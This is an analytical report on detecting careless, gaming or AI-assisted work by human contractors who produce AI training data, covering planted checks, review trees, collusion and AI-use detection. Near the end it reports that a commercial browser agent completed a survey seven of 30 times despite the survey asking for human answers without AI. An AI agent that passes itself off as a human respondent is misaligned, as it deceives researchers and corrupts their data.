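When several people rate each item, the Dawid–Skene method can correct for a consistent saboteur. Once it estimates that someone reliably picks the worse answer, it treats that person's vote for A as evidence for B. Random votes provide no evidence either way, so a person who switches between sabotage and random choices, as this contractor did, is less useful to the method than a consistent saboteur. The method would also fail if saboteurs outnumbered honest raters, but there is no evidence that this has happened.

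### Working conditions as a cause

Low pay gives contractors a reason to work less carefully, and many also work unpaid hours. John, a British contractor for Outlier whom AlgorithmWatch interviewed, had done 36 paid hours and 12 unpaid hours of training after three months, which reduced his starting rate of $15 an hour to $11.25 at most. An American contractor estimated the rate at less than $5 an hour with all unpaid time included. Contractors who aren't paid for the time they spend learning a project can still raise their hourly earnings by rushing the items.

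Perrigo (2025) reports in *Meta's $15 Billion Scale AI Deal Could Leave Gig Workers Behind* that Remotasks failed to meet basic standards for fair pay, contracts and management in an Oxford Internet Institute assessment. Steve McKinney, a former contractor, alleged in a December 2024 lawsuit against Scale that the company promised $25 an hour and paid only part of it. Plaintiffs in an earlier class action accused Invisible Technologies of failing to pay overtime and paying wages late. These allegations about pay don't establish that underpaid contractors produced worse data.

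Suddenly losing work may matter as much as low pay. 科技迷M (2026), in *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is to teach AI to replace them"), describes a writer called Katya who joined a well-paid Mercor project. Mercor paused it two days after she started and cancelled it a few days later. The next offer came on a Sunday, with an introductory meeting 45 minutes after signing. She accepted and worked until she had to sleep, because she was afraid this job would vanish too. Tired people make more mistakes, and people who expect a project to end next week have less reason to protect their reputation on it.

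Scale has also cut contractors without warning. Ettinger, in *AI firm fires 1,000 contractors*, reports that it dropped more than 1,000 people in one day, and that some said the company disconnected them while they were typing. Scale blamed a "shift in business strategy". The video captioning project instead let annotators who kept scoring badly correct their own work or take more training. It had good reason not to drop them lightly, because annotators typically needed one and a half to three months of paid training to reach 90% accuracy.

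There is little direct evidence that poor conditions distort preference ratings, as *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) acknowledges. It argues that strain on raters could plausibly do so, but relies mainly on research into content moderation and similar work. Higher pay does not fully solve the problem. *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (2023), based on a survey of Mechanical Turk workers, warns that very high pay attracts spammers, so attentive workers have to hurry before the spammers take all the tasks. Even a well-treated contractor may do less when a client checks only a sample, a problem that *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) analyses mathematically.

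Poor conditions probably explain some gaming, but not all of it. Workers' complaints about the checks themselves deserve more attention. The Mechanical Turk workers considered some common quality controls ineffective and unfair, and workers who think a score is arbitrary have little reason to earn it honestly.

### Wrongful accusations

An honest contractor can also appear to be cheating. *A Scale AI Subsidiary Targeted Small Businesses for Data* (2024), an article from Inc., describes the case of Dawn Alderson, a hair salon owner who sold spreadsheets about her business to Remotasks for a project called Bulba Ice. The company accepted three of her first five spreadsheets and paid her $2,100. She then produced 37 more over one weekend. Months later, Remotasks rejected all 37 because they repeated certain questions across submissions. Alderson says a manager had told her this was allowed,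 and she believes the company owes her $25,000.

If Alderson's account is right, her 37 spreadsheets repeated questions because she was following instructions, but an auditor could easily take the repetition for padding. She had little chance to clear this up because the company had removed her from the project's chat channel three weeks earlier. A former manager said they had been the only person in their role, with thousands of submissions to handle, and that the company had advised against answering contributors' questions. Scale said it had contacted every participant about their submissions and paid in full for eligible data, but several participants disputed this.

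Other contractors lose money they have already earned. An Outlier worker in India earned roughly $20 to $30 comparing answers from AI models. While waiting to be paid, the worker got an email saying the account was suspended for breaching company policy. The worker asked why and got no proper response. *The Data-Production Dispositif* describes similar cases on other platforms, where a ban cuts workers off from their earnings. The threat of losing pay may discourage gaming, but honest workers are hurt just as much when a vendor suspends them by mistake.

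Some wrongful removals happen by chance. Suppose a vendor has 1,000 writers, of whom 50 click at random and 950 work carefully, with approval rates of 74% and 88% as before. If it removes everyone whose approval rate is below 80% after 20 items, it will remove about 31 random clickers and 70 careful writers. If it waits for 100 items, it will remove about 45 random clickers and only five careful writers. But by then each random clicker will have submitted another 80 ratings, about half of them wrong.

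## Setting pay and hidden checks so that careful review pays

A vendor that removes cheats after the fact has already bought their work, and it removes some honest people along with them. It would do better if cheating didn't pay in the first place. A contractor who cares only about money will skip the careful work unless:

chance of getting caught × loss when caught ≥ gain from the shortcut

A specialist who earns $45 an hour gains $15 by skipping 20 minutes of fact-checking on a written answer. If auditors read 5% of answers and notice 60% of the faults in them, the writer of a faulty answer has a 3% chance of being caught, so the loss from being caught must be at least $500 to offset the gain. Over 20 such answers, the chance of being caught at least once rises to 46%, but the gains also add up, so the required loss per catch stays the same.

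That calculation assumes that every skipped check leaves a fault. If only one answer in five contains a fault for the specialist to find, the chance drops to 0.6% and the required loss rises to $2,500.

No vendor can take $500 out of the fee for one answer, so most of the penalty has to come from losing future work. If the project pays $10 an hour more than the specialist could earn elsewhere, dismissal costs the specialist $500 only if they expected at least 50 more hours of work. Short projects and rented accounts reduce that loss. Steady, well-paid work is therefore part of the deterrent.

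### Catching reviewers who approve everything

A reviewer's easiest shortcut is to approve items without reading them. The vendor finds out only if an item was wrong, an auditor reads it and the auditor notices the error. If 8% of items reach the reviewer wrong, auditors read 5% of items and they notice 80% of errors, the chance of exposing the reviewer is 0.32% per item, or 27% over 100 items. It would take about 930 items to reach a 95% chance. Better writers make careless reviewers harder to catch. If they cut the error rate to 2%, reaching the same 95% chance would take about 3,700 items.

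*Incentives for Truthful Peer Grading* (de Alfaro, Shavlovsky and Polychronopoulos, 2015) describes a similar case in a university class where 83 students graded one another's homework. The first assignments were easy and much of the work deserved full marks, so students found that they could give full marks without reading. By the thirteenth assignment, 60% of them were doing so. Students who graded honestly got worse scores for their reviewing because they disagreed with the other graders.

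Planted errors solve much of this problem. If each item has a 5% chance of being a planted error, a reviewer who approves everything has a 64% chance of being caught at least once within 20 items, compared with 6% under the audits described above.

Missing one planted error is weak evidence of carelessness, because a careful reviewer who catches 60% of errors still misses 40%. Missing five in a row is stronger evidence, since that reviewer would do so only about 1% of the time. Some planted items should be correct, or a reviewer could pass by rejecting everything. The correct items also let the vendor estimate each reviewer's damage rate.

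### What a penalty costs careful people

Since careful reviewers sometimes fail the checks too, the loss has to satisfy a stricter condition:

(chance of a penalty when careless − chance when careful) × loss ≥ gain

Suppose a review pays $1.50 and approving an item without reading it saves the reviewer time worth $1.30. The table shows the smallest penalty that would deter unread approvals, and what that penalty would cost a careful reviewer on average. Careful reviewers catch 60% of ordinary errors and 90% of easy ones.

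| Check | Chance of penalty per item, careless | Chance, careful | Penalty needed | Average cost to a careful reviewer, per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit of 5% of items | 0.32% | 0.13% | $677 | $0.87 |
| Planted errors of ordinary difficulty | 5% | 2% | $43 | $0.87 |
| Easy planted errors | 5% | 0.5% | $29 | $0.14 |

With either of the first two checks, a careful reviewer would lose more than half their pay. Reviewers with other options would leave, and the vendor would keep those who had none or who expected to cheat the check. Checking more often allows a smaller penalty but doesn't change the average cost to careful reviewers, because they pay the penalty more often. That cost falls only when the check is better at telling careful reviewers from careless ones.

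So a vendor should penalize reviewers only for missing errors that anyone who read the item would notice. It can then leave careful reviewers no worse off by paying $1.64 a review instead of $1.50. Catching an easy error shows only that a reviewer read the item, so the vendor also needs hard errors, such as the one in the warfarin item, to test what reviewers know. It should use the results from those to train reviewers and decide who reviews what.

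### Choosing planted items

A planted item should look like the rest of the work and have an answer that careful people agree on. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* derives both requirements from a mathematical model and tests the first. Its researchers recruited 90 people on Prolific to pick the safer chatbot answer in each of nine pairs. Two of the pairs were planted, and anyone who got both right earned a bonus worth half the base pay. The planted pairs looked like all the others for half the participants, while the rest saw the same pairs with a line identifying them as attention checks and giving the answer to select.

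With the natural-looking checks, people who passed got 92.2% of the other seven pairs right, and people who failed got 81.1%. With the announced checks, the figures were 90.3% and 83.3%. The gap was wider with the natural-looking checks, at 11 points against 7, but with only 45 people in each half of the experiment, this difference could easily be chance. The experiment also can't show whether checks made anybody try harder, because everyone faced some kind of check.

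The researchers planted pairs whose answers a reward model predicted with near certainty. Finding pairs this way takes little work, but such predictions can be wrong, so the researchers suggest having experts screen the candidates.

Hidden checks need items with a clear answer because careless rating is hard to detect on items where people disagree. If 70% of people prefer the shorter of two responses, two careful raters will agree 58% of the time. A rater who clicks at random on a fifth of such items will agree with a careful one 56.4% of the time, a difference that hardly any vendor could detect. When 99% of people prefer the same response, two careful raters will agree 98% of the time, while the rater who sometimes clicks at random will agree with a careful one 88% of the time.

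Ordinary preference data contain many close calls. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, calculated how many items an expert must inspect to tell a fully committed rater from one who sometimes clicks at random. The answer was between 100 and 500 items per rater on three of four datasets. They point out that a company that could afford this could have the experts do the rating instead.

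One proposal is to give raters some items twice, as some platforms already do. In a model of this check, a committed rater with stable tastes always repeats the same choice, while a rater who clicks at random on a fifth of items repeats it 90% of the time. The model covers only random clicking and leaves out fixed habits, which such checks miss.

### Pass marks and bonuses

Contractors who know the rules can also reduce their effort until they barely pass. Suppose a bonus requires getting at least 80% of planted items right. With 10 planted items, a contractor whose accuracy slips from 95% to 85% has their chance of a bonus fall from 99% to 82%. With 100 planted items, the same slip lowers the chance by only about 7 percentage points, because luck matters less and 85% accuracy is usually enough to pass. Adding planted items therefore makes it safer to ease off, unless the vendor also raises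 the pass mark.

Liu and colleagues calculated how quickly extra checks shrink the gap between the client's results and what it could achieve if it saw everyone's effort directly. With n checked items and a single pass mark, the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n), so going from 25 items to 100 removes a little over half of it. If the bonus rises steadily with the score, the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and the same increase removes three quarters. These rates describe large samples, so they don't settle which scheme is better with five planted items. A bonus that rises with the score does have a practical advantage, because a careful person doesn't lose all of it over one unlucky miss.

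Real workers seem to calculate less precisely than the model's workers. In randomized experiments on Mechanical Turk, Ho, Suri and colleagues (*Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, 2015) found that bonuses for good work improved quality on some tasks, and that the exact threshold for earning one made little difference. In two other Mechanical Turk experiments, Yin, Chen and Sun (*The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets*) found that the size of a bonus by itself affected neither quality nor effort.

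Bonuses can also encourage speed instead of care. In *How not to motivate online workers*, Fest, Kvaløy and colleagues found in large field experiments that monetary rewards significantly increased how much people produced, while simple messages of praise, or messages that gave people a figure for comparison, could significantly reduce it. A vendor with a backlog might welcome more output, but a reviewer who speeds up is probably reading less. It would therefore be wasteful to start with a large bonus. A modest bonus that depends on how well reviewers handle planted items is a better first experiment.

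### The review tree

Someone has to know the right answers to the planted items, and on a large project that person has little time. De Alfaro and colleagues looked for a way for one trusted grader to keep a whole class grading honestly.

In the simpler scheme, the instructor grades a random sample of the homework, and any student who graded one of the same submissions gets a score based on how close the two grades are. In the worked example, a student who spends five minutes on each of five submissions needs about a 50% chance that the instructor also grades one of them. The instructor has to grade 13 submissions for a class of 100, and would have to grade about 1,300 for 10,000 people.

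The review tree keeps the instructor's work constant as the class grows. The instructor, at the root, grades five submissions, one in common with each of five students. Each of those students shares one submission with each of five more, and so on down. Five levels contain 3,905 students, each of whom grades five submissions from scratch. No student knows which of their submissions the person above has also graded, and each loses points equal to the square of the difference between the two grades.

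Theorem 2 of the paper states that, if everyone is rational, honest grading is the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only combination of strategies in which nobody could do better by changing their own. The proof works down the tree. The instructor grades truthfully by assumption. Now suppose that everyone on some level grades truthfully, and consider a student one level below. Any of the student's five submissions could be the shared one, so the expected loss is:

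average over the five submissions of (student's grade − true quality)²

This is zero if all five grades are right and positive otherwise, so the student does best by grading honestly. The same reasoning applies to the next level, and eventually to the whole tree.

Theorem 2 assumes that careful grading takes no effort. Theorem 3 includes the effort and shows that people are better off being honest if the penalty exceeds K times the cost of that effort, where K is the number of people under each person. This is the same deterrence condition with a 1/K chance of getting caught. With K = 5, deterring the $15 shortcut takes a penalty of just over $75 instead of $500. But the client pays for a lot of duplicate work, since about a fifth of all answers repeat someone else's.

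### Where the theorem's assumptions fail

The proof assumes that the person at the root can see the correct answer. In practice, each person gains by matching the grade they expect from above. A supervisor's random slips don't distort this incentive, because they add the same expected penalty whatever the person below answers, but shared beliefs do. If the client's expert follows the mistaken rule about referring users to professionals, the tree will reward 3,905 people for saying that ibuprofen is fine with warfarin. On matters of taste, the tree rewards people for matching the expert's preferences.

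The proof also assumes that everyone is rational, but people get tired or stop caring. Each of the five people directly below the root has 780 others beneath them. If one of the five starts giving top marks to everything, the people directly below that person do best by copying, and then so do the people below them.

Even rational people have little reason to read the work when nearly all of it is good. The expected loss from always giving the top mark is the variance of the true grades plus the square of the gap between the top mark and the average. On a ten-point scale, that loss is 13 when the grades average 7 with a variance of 4, but 1.25 when they average 9.5 with a variance of 1. Planted errors would also help by making the quality of the work more varied.

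Finally, the theorem excludes most collusion by assumption. De Alfaro and colleagues assume that students see anonymous submissions and can tell them apart only by quality, so two students can't agree on a special grade for a particular submission. They report that nobody using their grading software had tried this. Contractors who depend on the income have a stronger motive to collude than students do, and they can find one another in large chat channels.

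The classroom evidence covers only the simpler scheme, not the tree. Across 93 assignments from before instructors' grades counted, 24.3% of students gave top marks to everything they graded. The share was 11.3% across 31 assignments that instructors or their assistants also graded. When instructors checked top marks on these 31 assignments, their grades were within 10% of the students' 73.3% of the time, so many of the remaining top marks were deserved. De Alfaro and colleagues conclude that collusion on unjustified top marks "effectively ceased", which seems too strong when about a quarter of the checked top marks were off by more than 10%. Instructors also chose whether to use the scheme, so the classes that used it may have differed in other ways.

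### Deals between writers and reviewers

Tirole (1985), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, an early version of a 1986 article, explains why collusion damages a chain of supervision. In one example, an engineer inspects a sample of a worker's output and tells the employer how many pieces are faulty. If the engineer and worker can't make private deals, the employer can pay the engineer a fixed wage, which leaves the engineer no reason to lie. But the worker loses money when the engineer reports faults, so if private deals are possible, the worker would gain by paying the engineer not to report them. In the extreme case, where the employer can see only that the goods have arrived, the engineer's reports become worthless and the employer might as well not hire an engineer.

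The same problem limits how far a vendor can rely on penalties. Suppose a writer loses $20 when a reviewer rejects an item, and the reviewer earns $5 for a justified rejection. If the writer offers the reviewer a favour worth between $5 and $20 to pass the item, both end up better off than with an honest report. Paying the reviewer $20 per rejection would remove the temptation but create a strong reason to reject good work. If the penalty were $500, the writer could afford a much bigger favour.

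Tirole thinks most favours don't involve money, since payments are easier to prove. He cites the sociologist Michel Crozier's research on French organizations, including the state tobacco monopoly, where foremen covered for their workers and got a calmer workshop in return. These arrangements depend on people dealing with each other repeatedly, so Tirole's remedies include rotating supervisors and bringing in independent auditors. An employer can also give a supervisor a fixed sum to divide among the workers, so that giving one worker more leaves less for the others, although this doesn't prevent favouritism.

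A vendor can do much to encourage careful review by assigning items at random and hiding names. Hiding names also makes planted items a better check, because a reviewer who can see who wrote each item can approve everything from a friend, check everyone else's items properly, and still do well on the planted ones.

Later theory suggests when collusion matters less. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) also considers deals made in advance, in which the worker pays the supervisor not to look at all. In its model, the employer can ignore such deals if supervision is likely to produce information cheaply. *On Monitoring and Collusion in Hierarchies* (Kessler, 2000) finds that collusion costs the employer nothing extra if the supervisor reports "hard" information, which is evidence that others can verify. That is another reason to have reviewers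 name the source they checked, since an auditor can look up a drug interaction but can't verify that an answer "reads well".

### Reputation

A contractor with a good reputation that clients can see has something to lose. *Does lack of reputation help the crowdsourcing industry?* (2011) calls Mechanical Turk a "market for lemons", in which good workers can't distinguish themselves from the crowd, so clients won't pay extra for quality. It reports that effective wages of $1 an hour or less were not uncommon. A contractor in that position loses very little if caught doing careless work. If vendors gave contractors a record of their results on planted items to take to their next project, contractors would have a reason to work carefully even in the last week of a project.

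Reputation scores are reliable only if the people who give them are honest. *Boomerang*, a study of reputation on crowdsourcing platforms, describes a system in which ratings have consequences for the people who give them. A vendor could copy the idea by sending reviewers more work from the writers they approve most often, so that anyone who approved bad work would have to review more of it. This would also create the long relationships that Tirole warns about, so it would suit projects where reviewers are too generous better than projects where collusion is likely.

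### Planted items in practice

*Fine-grained Activities of People Worldwide* (Byrne, Castañón and colleagues, 2022) describes a working system that combines several of these ideas. Freelancers in 33 countries used a phone app to film and label everyday activities, producing 1.45 million clips. The organizers promoted some of these freelancers to reviewer based on the quality of their past work and their interest in the job. Usually three reviewers scored each video, and the freelancer who submitted it got paid only if the average score was high enough, so one friendly reviewer couldn't guarantee payment.

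Reviewers earned a fixed fee for each review, whatever they decided. This gave them no financial reason to favour approval or rejection, but it did reward speed. To counter that, the organizers added videos for which they already knew the correct verdict. An administrator had already reviewed some of these, and the organizers had used software to corrupt others deliberately. Reviewers received feedback on their results. Byrne and colleagues don't report how many of these videos the reviewers caught, so the case shows that such a system can run at scale, but not how well it worked.

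Software can corrupt as many videos as a vendor wants, but artificial damage may look different from real mistakes. Reviewers can also learn to recognize planted items that a vendor reuses too often. A reviewer who recognizes half of them, rejects those and approves everything else unread will have a measured catch rate of 50%, not far below a careful reviewer's 60%. Telling these two reviewers apart reliably would take around 150 planted errors, or 3,000 reviews if one item in 20 is planted.

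The best source of new planted items is probably the real errors that auditors and specialists find, since these come from ordinary work and look like it. A vendor with 50 reviewers who each check 400 items a week needs to show them planted items 1,000 times a week. If it retires each item after ten uses, it needs 100 new ones a week. Having a specialist confirm the answers at $9 each costs $900, and paying reviewers $1.50 for each planted item they check costs another $1,500. The total of $2,400 is 8% of the weekly review bill of $30,000.

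## Handling contractors' own use of AI

Planted items catch people who answer without reading. They are much less effective against a contractor who pastes the item into a chatbot, because the chatbot's answer is often right. Vendors forbid using chatbots this way because their clients are paying for human judgement and could get a chatbot's opinion for far less. To enforce the ban fairly, a vendor needs a rough idea of how many contractors break it, since that affects how much the vendor can trust any test for AI use.

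### How common it is

The first estimate came from Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*. In June 2023 they paid workers on Mechanical Turk $1 to summarize the abstract of a medical paper, and estimated that AI had helped to produce 33–46% of the summaries. They had only 46 summaries from 44 people, and the task was tedious for people and easy for a chatbot. A month later, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, repeated the task with 168 people on Prolific and got a similar figure of about a third. Both results apply to one kind of task in the summer of 2023, though later writers often quote them as if they applied to online work in general.

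Simone Zhang, Janet Xu and AJ Alvero surveyed about 800 workers on Prolific, in a study published in 2025 and described earlier in *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate* (Zulkey, 2024). About a third said they had used AI to help answer open-ended survey questions, but fewer than 10% did so very frequently. Most often, they used it because they needed help expressing their thoughts, and many also used it when the instructions were unclear.

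*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected written answers from online workers. Of those 100, 44 had noticed AI use in their data. This 44% is a share of researchers, not of workers or answers, so a researcher who found one AI-written answer among a thousand counts the same as one who found five hundred. Among those with more than five years' experience, the figure was 60%, perhaps because they had run more studies.

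The best measurement so far comes from *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, October 2026). The study collected chat histories and records of paid work from 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly, and identified chats that took place during a study and supplied part of an answer. Of these workers, 68% had used ChatGPT in this way at least once, but it affected only 1% of their 712,930 submissions, and the rate did not rise in more than three years.

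These two figures are compatible because 21 workers made 64% of the assisted submissions, about 217 each. The other 258 or so workers who had ever used ChatGPT on a study averaged about ten assisted submissions each, out of roughly 1,750 submissions per person.

Sehgal and colleagues also surveyed 2,500 Prolific workers, and only 11% said they had ever used AI on a study. But 63% of the sample used ChatGPT weekly, and if those users relied on AI in studies at the rate found in the chat histories, the true figure would be above 40%. Fear of admitting it doesn't seem to explain the gap. Other participants could hide their answer about AI because they reported only how many statements on a list were true, yet the estimate rose only to 14%. Perhaps people forget asking a chatbot an occasional question, or don't count it as help.

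AI use varies greatly between platforms. In the summer of 2025, Xu and Malkin (*A Penny for Your Prompts*, 2026) ran the same five-minute survey on two platforms and flagged participants who admitted using AI or whose copying and pasting suggested it. They flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 84% on Mechanical Turk. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, so a few organized operators may account for much of the difference.

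None of these studies included contractors who train chatbots. The AI-written spam at Scale AI shows that some of these contractors use AI, but not how many. Sehgal and colleagues found AI use more likely on longer and better-paid studies, which suggests a higher rate among contractors who spend hours on one item. But contractors can lose a well-paid job for using AI, whereas the Prolific workers were almost always paid.

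### The OpenAI dismissals

In September 2026, Cox reported that several contractors hired to improve OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for using AI. One contractor called using AI "pretty much the one thing that will get you kicked off". Another admitted using it and shared what appeared to be a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of the work. This person said they had "just needed a little boost" and felt no joy in the job.

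An internal document tells reviewers to look for AI use by judging the overall pattern of clues, such as repetitive words, punctuation typical of chatbots and very fast work, rather than relying on any one of them. It bars them from using GPTZero or any other detection program, because such programs "are not reliable". It also bars them from using AI themselves, even for translation or grammar.

Two of the contractors Cox interviewed worked for Mercor. A Mercor spokesperson said that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects, that it invests heavily in tools to detect misuse, and that it immediately removes any expert it confirms has used AI. The spokesperson did not explain how Mercor confirms a case.

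The ban on detection programs is sensible, but it leaves reviewers relying on their own impressions. Contractors post examples in chat channels and ask one another whether they look AI-generated, and one contractor told Cox that the answer is usually yes. Unless someone later finds out whether the examples were AI-generated, these exchanges will make reviewers more confident without making them more accurate.

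### Why reviewers miss it

Most checks look for signs of carelessness, such as gibberish, missing parts or answers to the wrong question. Chatbot text rarely has these faults. Researchers on Prolific approved 99.6% of the AI-assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found, and 99.7% of the others. They had decided whether to pay for 60 AI-assisted submissions to studies whose instructions explicitly prohibited AI, and they paid for all 60. Researchers on Prolific reject few submissions of any kind, though, so a vendor's trained reviewers may do better.

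Speed is also a poor sign of AI use. Of the 44 researchers who had noticed AI use, 28 mentioned unusually fast work as a clue. Yet the people Xu and Malkin suspected of using AI took a median of about ten minutes to complete the survey, compared with six for everyone else. That difference could be due to chance, but it doesn't support the idea that AI users finish early.

Xu and Malkin also had two people read the answers and judge which came from AI. The readers passed 11 participants flagged by the copying records or their own admissions and suspected six flagged by neither, and nobody knows which verdicts were right.

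Some older checks still help. Only 67% of suspected AI users correctly answered a simple question about a paragraph they had just read, compared with 91% of the others. A chatbot gets this question right, so the suspected users who missed it had probably used AI for the writing and clicked through the rest without paying attention.

Ratings copied from an AI are even harder to spot than copied prose because there is no text to examine. About half of the AI-assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found included a choice, a rating or an exact answer. Prolific's AI detector screens only open-ended questions.

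### What a flag is worth

Suppose a test flags 80% of AI-written items and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. How often a flag is right depends on how many items are AI-written to begin with. For 1,000 items:

| Share written by AI | AI-written items flagged | Honest items flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 240 | 35 | 87% |
| 5% | 40 | 48 | 46% |
| 1% | 8 | 50 | 14% |

The test is equally good in every row. When AI use is as common as in the 2023 experiments, a flag is strong evidence. At the rate found on Prolific in 2026, six out of seven flags would be on honest work. So if a vendor succeeds in discouraging AI use, a larger share of the people it accuses will be honest, unless it also changes how it responds to flags.

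Real detectors may be worse than this one. When Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West tried GPTZero on ten summaries they had generated with ChatGPT, it recognized six. They also cite OpenAI's detector of the time, which recognized 26% of AI-written texts. A detector they trained for their particular task was right 97% of the time, even on abstracts it had not seen before. But to train it they needed summaries that people had written before ChatGPT existed, and a vendor starting a new kind of project has nothing similar. According to Velutharambath and colleagues, detectors still do substantially worse on paraphrased text and unfamiliar subjects, and worse again when a person and a model have written something together.

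### Several flags on one person

Repeated flags on a contractor's work don't settle whether the contractor used AI. If 5% of items are AI-written, a flagged item has a 46% chance of being AI-written. Two flags on the same person's work would raise that to 93% and three to over 99%, but this assumes that the flags are independent and that the person uses AI either always or never.

But the same person wrote all the items, so whatever made the test go wrong once, such as a formal, evenly structured style or English learned from textbooks, will probably do so again. Suppose a vendor has 1,000 writers, of whom 50 use AI for everything. Among the 950 honest writers, the test wrongly flags 32% of the items from one writer in ten and 2% of the items from the rest, so the average for honest writers is still 5%.

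The vendor checks 20 items from each writer and dismisses anyone with six or more flags. If false alarms were spread randomly among honest writers, the vendor would dismiss fewer than one of them on average. With the false alarms concentrated on 95 people, it would dismiss about 62 honest writers along with the 50 who used AI, so more than half of those dismissed would be innocent.

Requiring 12 flags would protect all but about one of the honest writers and still catch nearly all of the 50. But it would miss most people who used AI only some of the time. A person who uses it for about four items in ten gets flagged as often as an honest writer whose style happens to trigger flags, and checking more items will not separate the two.

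The same applies to the instruction to judge the overall pattern, because smooth sentences, repetitive words and frequent dashes can all come from one person's style. A reviewer who finds all three hasn't found three separate pieces of evidence. Evidence of a different kind, such as a record of pasted text or a conversation in which the writer can't explain the answer, would add more. In one response that Xu and Malkin examined, the pasted text included the words "Ask ChatGPT", which come from a button on the chatbot's page. That is close to proof, but few cases are so clear.

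### Whether AI-written feedback is worse

On some factual tasks, a chatbot's answer may be better than the contractor's own. Veselovsky and colleagues found that summaries classified as AI-written kept 40% of the keywords that carried essential information, while those classified as human-written kept 31%. Chatbots have improved a lot since then. If writers get 20% of factual ratings wrong and a chatbot gets 10% wrong, a writer who copies the chatbot halves their error rate. On the warfarin item, a current chatbot would probably choose B, and a contractor who didn't know about the interaction would do well to ask one.

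A client can buy a chatbot's answers directly, and it hires people mostly for questions its models answer badly. A chatbot that is right 90% of the time in general may be right far less often on questions chosen for their difficulty. The client also can't tell which answers were written with a chatbot's help, so it will pay for a specialist's knowledge and treat a copy of a chatbot's answer as a check on its models. Majority votes become less reliable too, because two contractors who consult the same chatbot are not giving independent answers.

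A client has no reason to want a chatbot's answer to a question of taste. In more than half of the AI-assisted submissions on Prolific, though, participants used AI for something subjective or personal, such as an attitude or a preference. Suppose 60% of people prefer a short answer about warfarin, and the chatbot always picks the long one. If one rating in ten secretly comes from the chatbot, recorded support for the short answer falls to 54%, and its lead under the Bradley–Terry formula shrinks from 0.41 points to 0.16. If one in five does, support falls to 48%, and most recorded ratings favor the long answer.

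Chatbots also make answers more alike. On the measure of similarity that Veselovsky and colleagues used, AI-written summaries scored 46% and human ones 27%. When Xu and Malkin asked people whom they would like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 suspected AI users named a scientist (several chose Alan Turing), compared with one of the other 153 participants. When asked how drone operators should handle their data, suspected AI users typically mentioned four themes and the others mentioned one. But only 11% of the suspected AI users said the operator should delete the data, compared with 30% of the others. The longer lists therefore don't help a client who wants to know what people care about most.

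How the contractor uses AI also matters. Xu, one of the researchers in Zulkey's article, distinguishes between getting help expressing an opinion and borrowing the opinion itself. The first seems fairly harmless, especially for a specialist writing in a second language, but Velutharambath and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which even light editing by a model could change a text's meaning and voice.

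The damage from contractors' AI use is uncertain. Sehgal and colleagues cite two simulations of research studies. In one, AI help with 10% of answers shrank a measured effect from 0.40 to 0.36 standard deviations. In the other, help with 4.4% of answers inflated a result by 2.3 percentage points. If contractors use AI as rarely as people did on Prolific, it should do less harm than an ordinary reviewer's mistakes. It is a bigger worry if it clusters in one project or specialism, where a handful of people may supply most of the data.

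### Copied feedback in training

Some researchers fear model collapse, in which models trained repeatedly on AI-generated text get worse. Rare words, facts and opinions tend to disappear first, because a model produces them less often than people do and the next model learns from that narrower sample. Cox mentions this danger when discussing the dismissed contractors. Of the 127 researchers who told Velutharambath and colleagues about the effects of AI-written answers, 12 raised the risk to future models.

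The theory does not apply directly here, because the worst results come from training repeatedly on a model's output with little fresh human data, whereas copied feedback is mixed with honest work. Developers also deliberately train on AI-generated data that they have chosen and filtered. It is unknown how much contractors' undisclosed copying harms a finished model.

A demonstration that a contractor copies from the model being trained will probably teach it little and slightly reinforce any mistakes the demonstration contains, so a client who pays $50 for one wastes most of the money. A demonstration copied from a stronger model might improve the trained model's factual accuracy but also pass on the stronger model's habits. Comparisons and rubrics copied from a chatbot can do more damage, because the chatbot's preferences and omissions then affect the scores of answers that no contractor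 saw.

### Bans and barriers

A ban is easy to issue and makes the client's wishes clear, but it doesn't stop everyone. In an experiment with 720 people on Prolific, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that 27.6% of summaries were AI-written when participants got no instructions about AI. Asking people directly not to use it lowered this to 24.0%. Also showing the text as an image, so that people couldn't copy it, lowered it to 15.9%. A vague request for a summary "in your own words" had almost no effect.

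Summaries from people who had received the direct request kept fewer of the important keywords, even when only summaries classified as human were compared. Perhaps some of the better "human" summaries in the other groups were written with AI help that the detector missed.

Xu and Malkin also tried a request and asked people to agree to it. The share they flagged on Prolific fell from 8% to zero, but with 50 people in each group, that is a difference of four people and could be due to chance.

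Xu and Malkin blocked copying and pasting for a group on Mechanical Turk. AI use seemed to fall, though they still suspected at least 27.5% of the group of using it. In addition, 29% of participants gave useless answers, such as "yes" to a question that asked for an explanation. Blocking also removes one of the best signs of AI use, so a vendor has to choose between making AI harder to use and making its use easier to detect. Xu and Malkin recommend leaving copying enabled and recording it.

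*Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026), a labelling study of posts about well-being, prohibited AI use, blocked known AI agents that can operate a web browser and flagged anyone who selected and copied the text of a post. The paper acknowledges that no protocol can fully rule out AI use.

Asking people to answer without AI can be an effective way to stop browser agents from completing a survey. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin told three commercial agents to complete their survey. When the survey asked for people's own answers without AI, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude each refused all 30 times, while Perplexity's agent completed it seven times out of 30. Agents have changed a lot since then, so a vendor should repeat the test before relying on such a request.

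### Disclosure and approved tools

A client can allow contractors to use AI for certain purposes and ask them to declare it, instead of banning it. Of the 120 researchers who answered Velutharambath and colleagues' question about whether AI help was acceptable, 61 thought it could be in some circumstances, most often for polishing language, and 14 said it never was. Allowing declared use would suit a medical specialist who struggles with written English.

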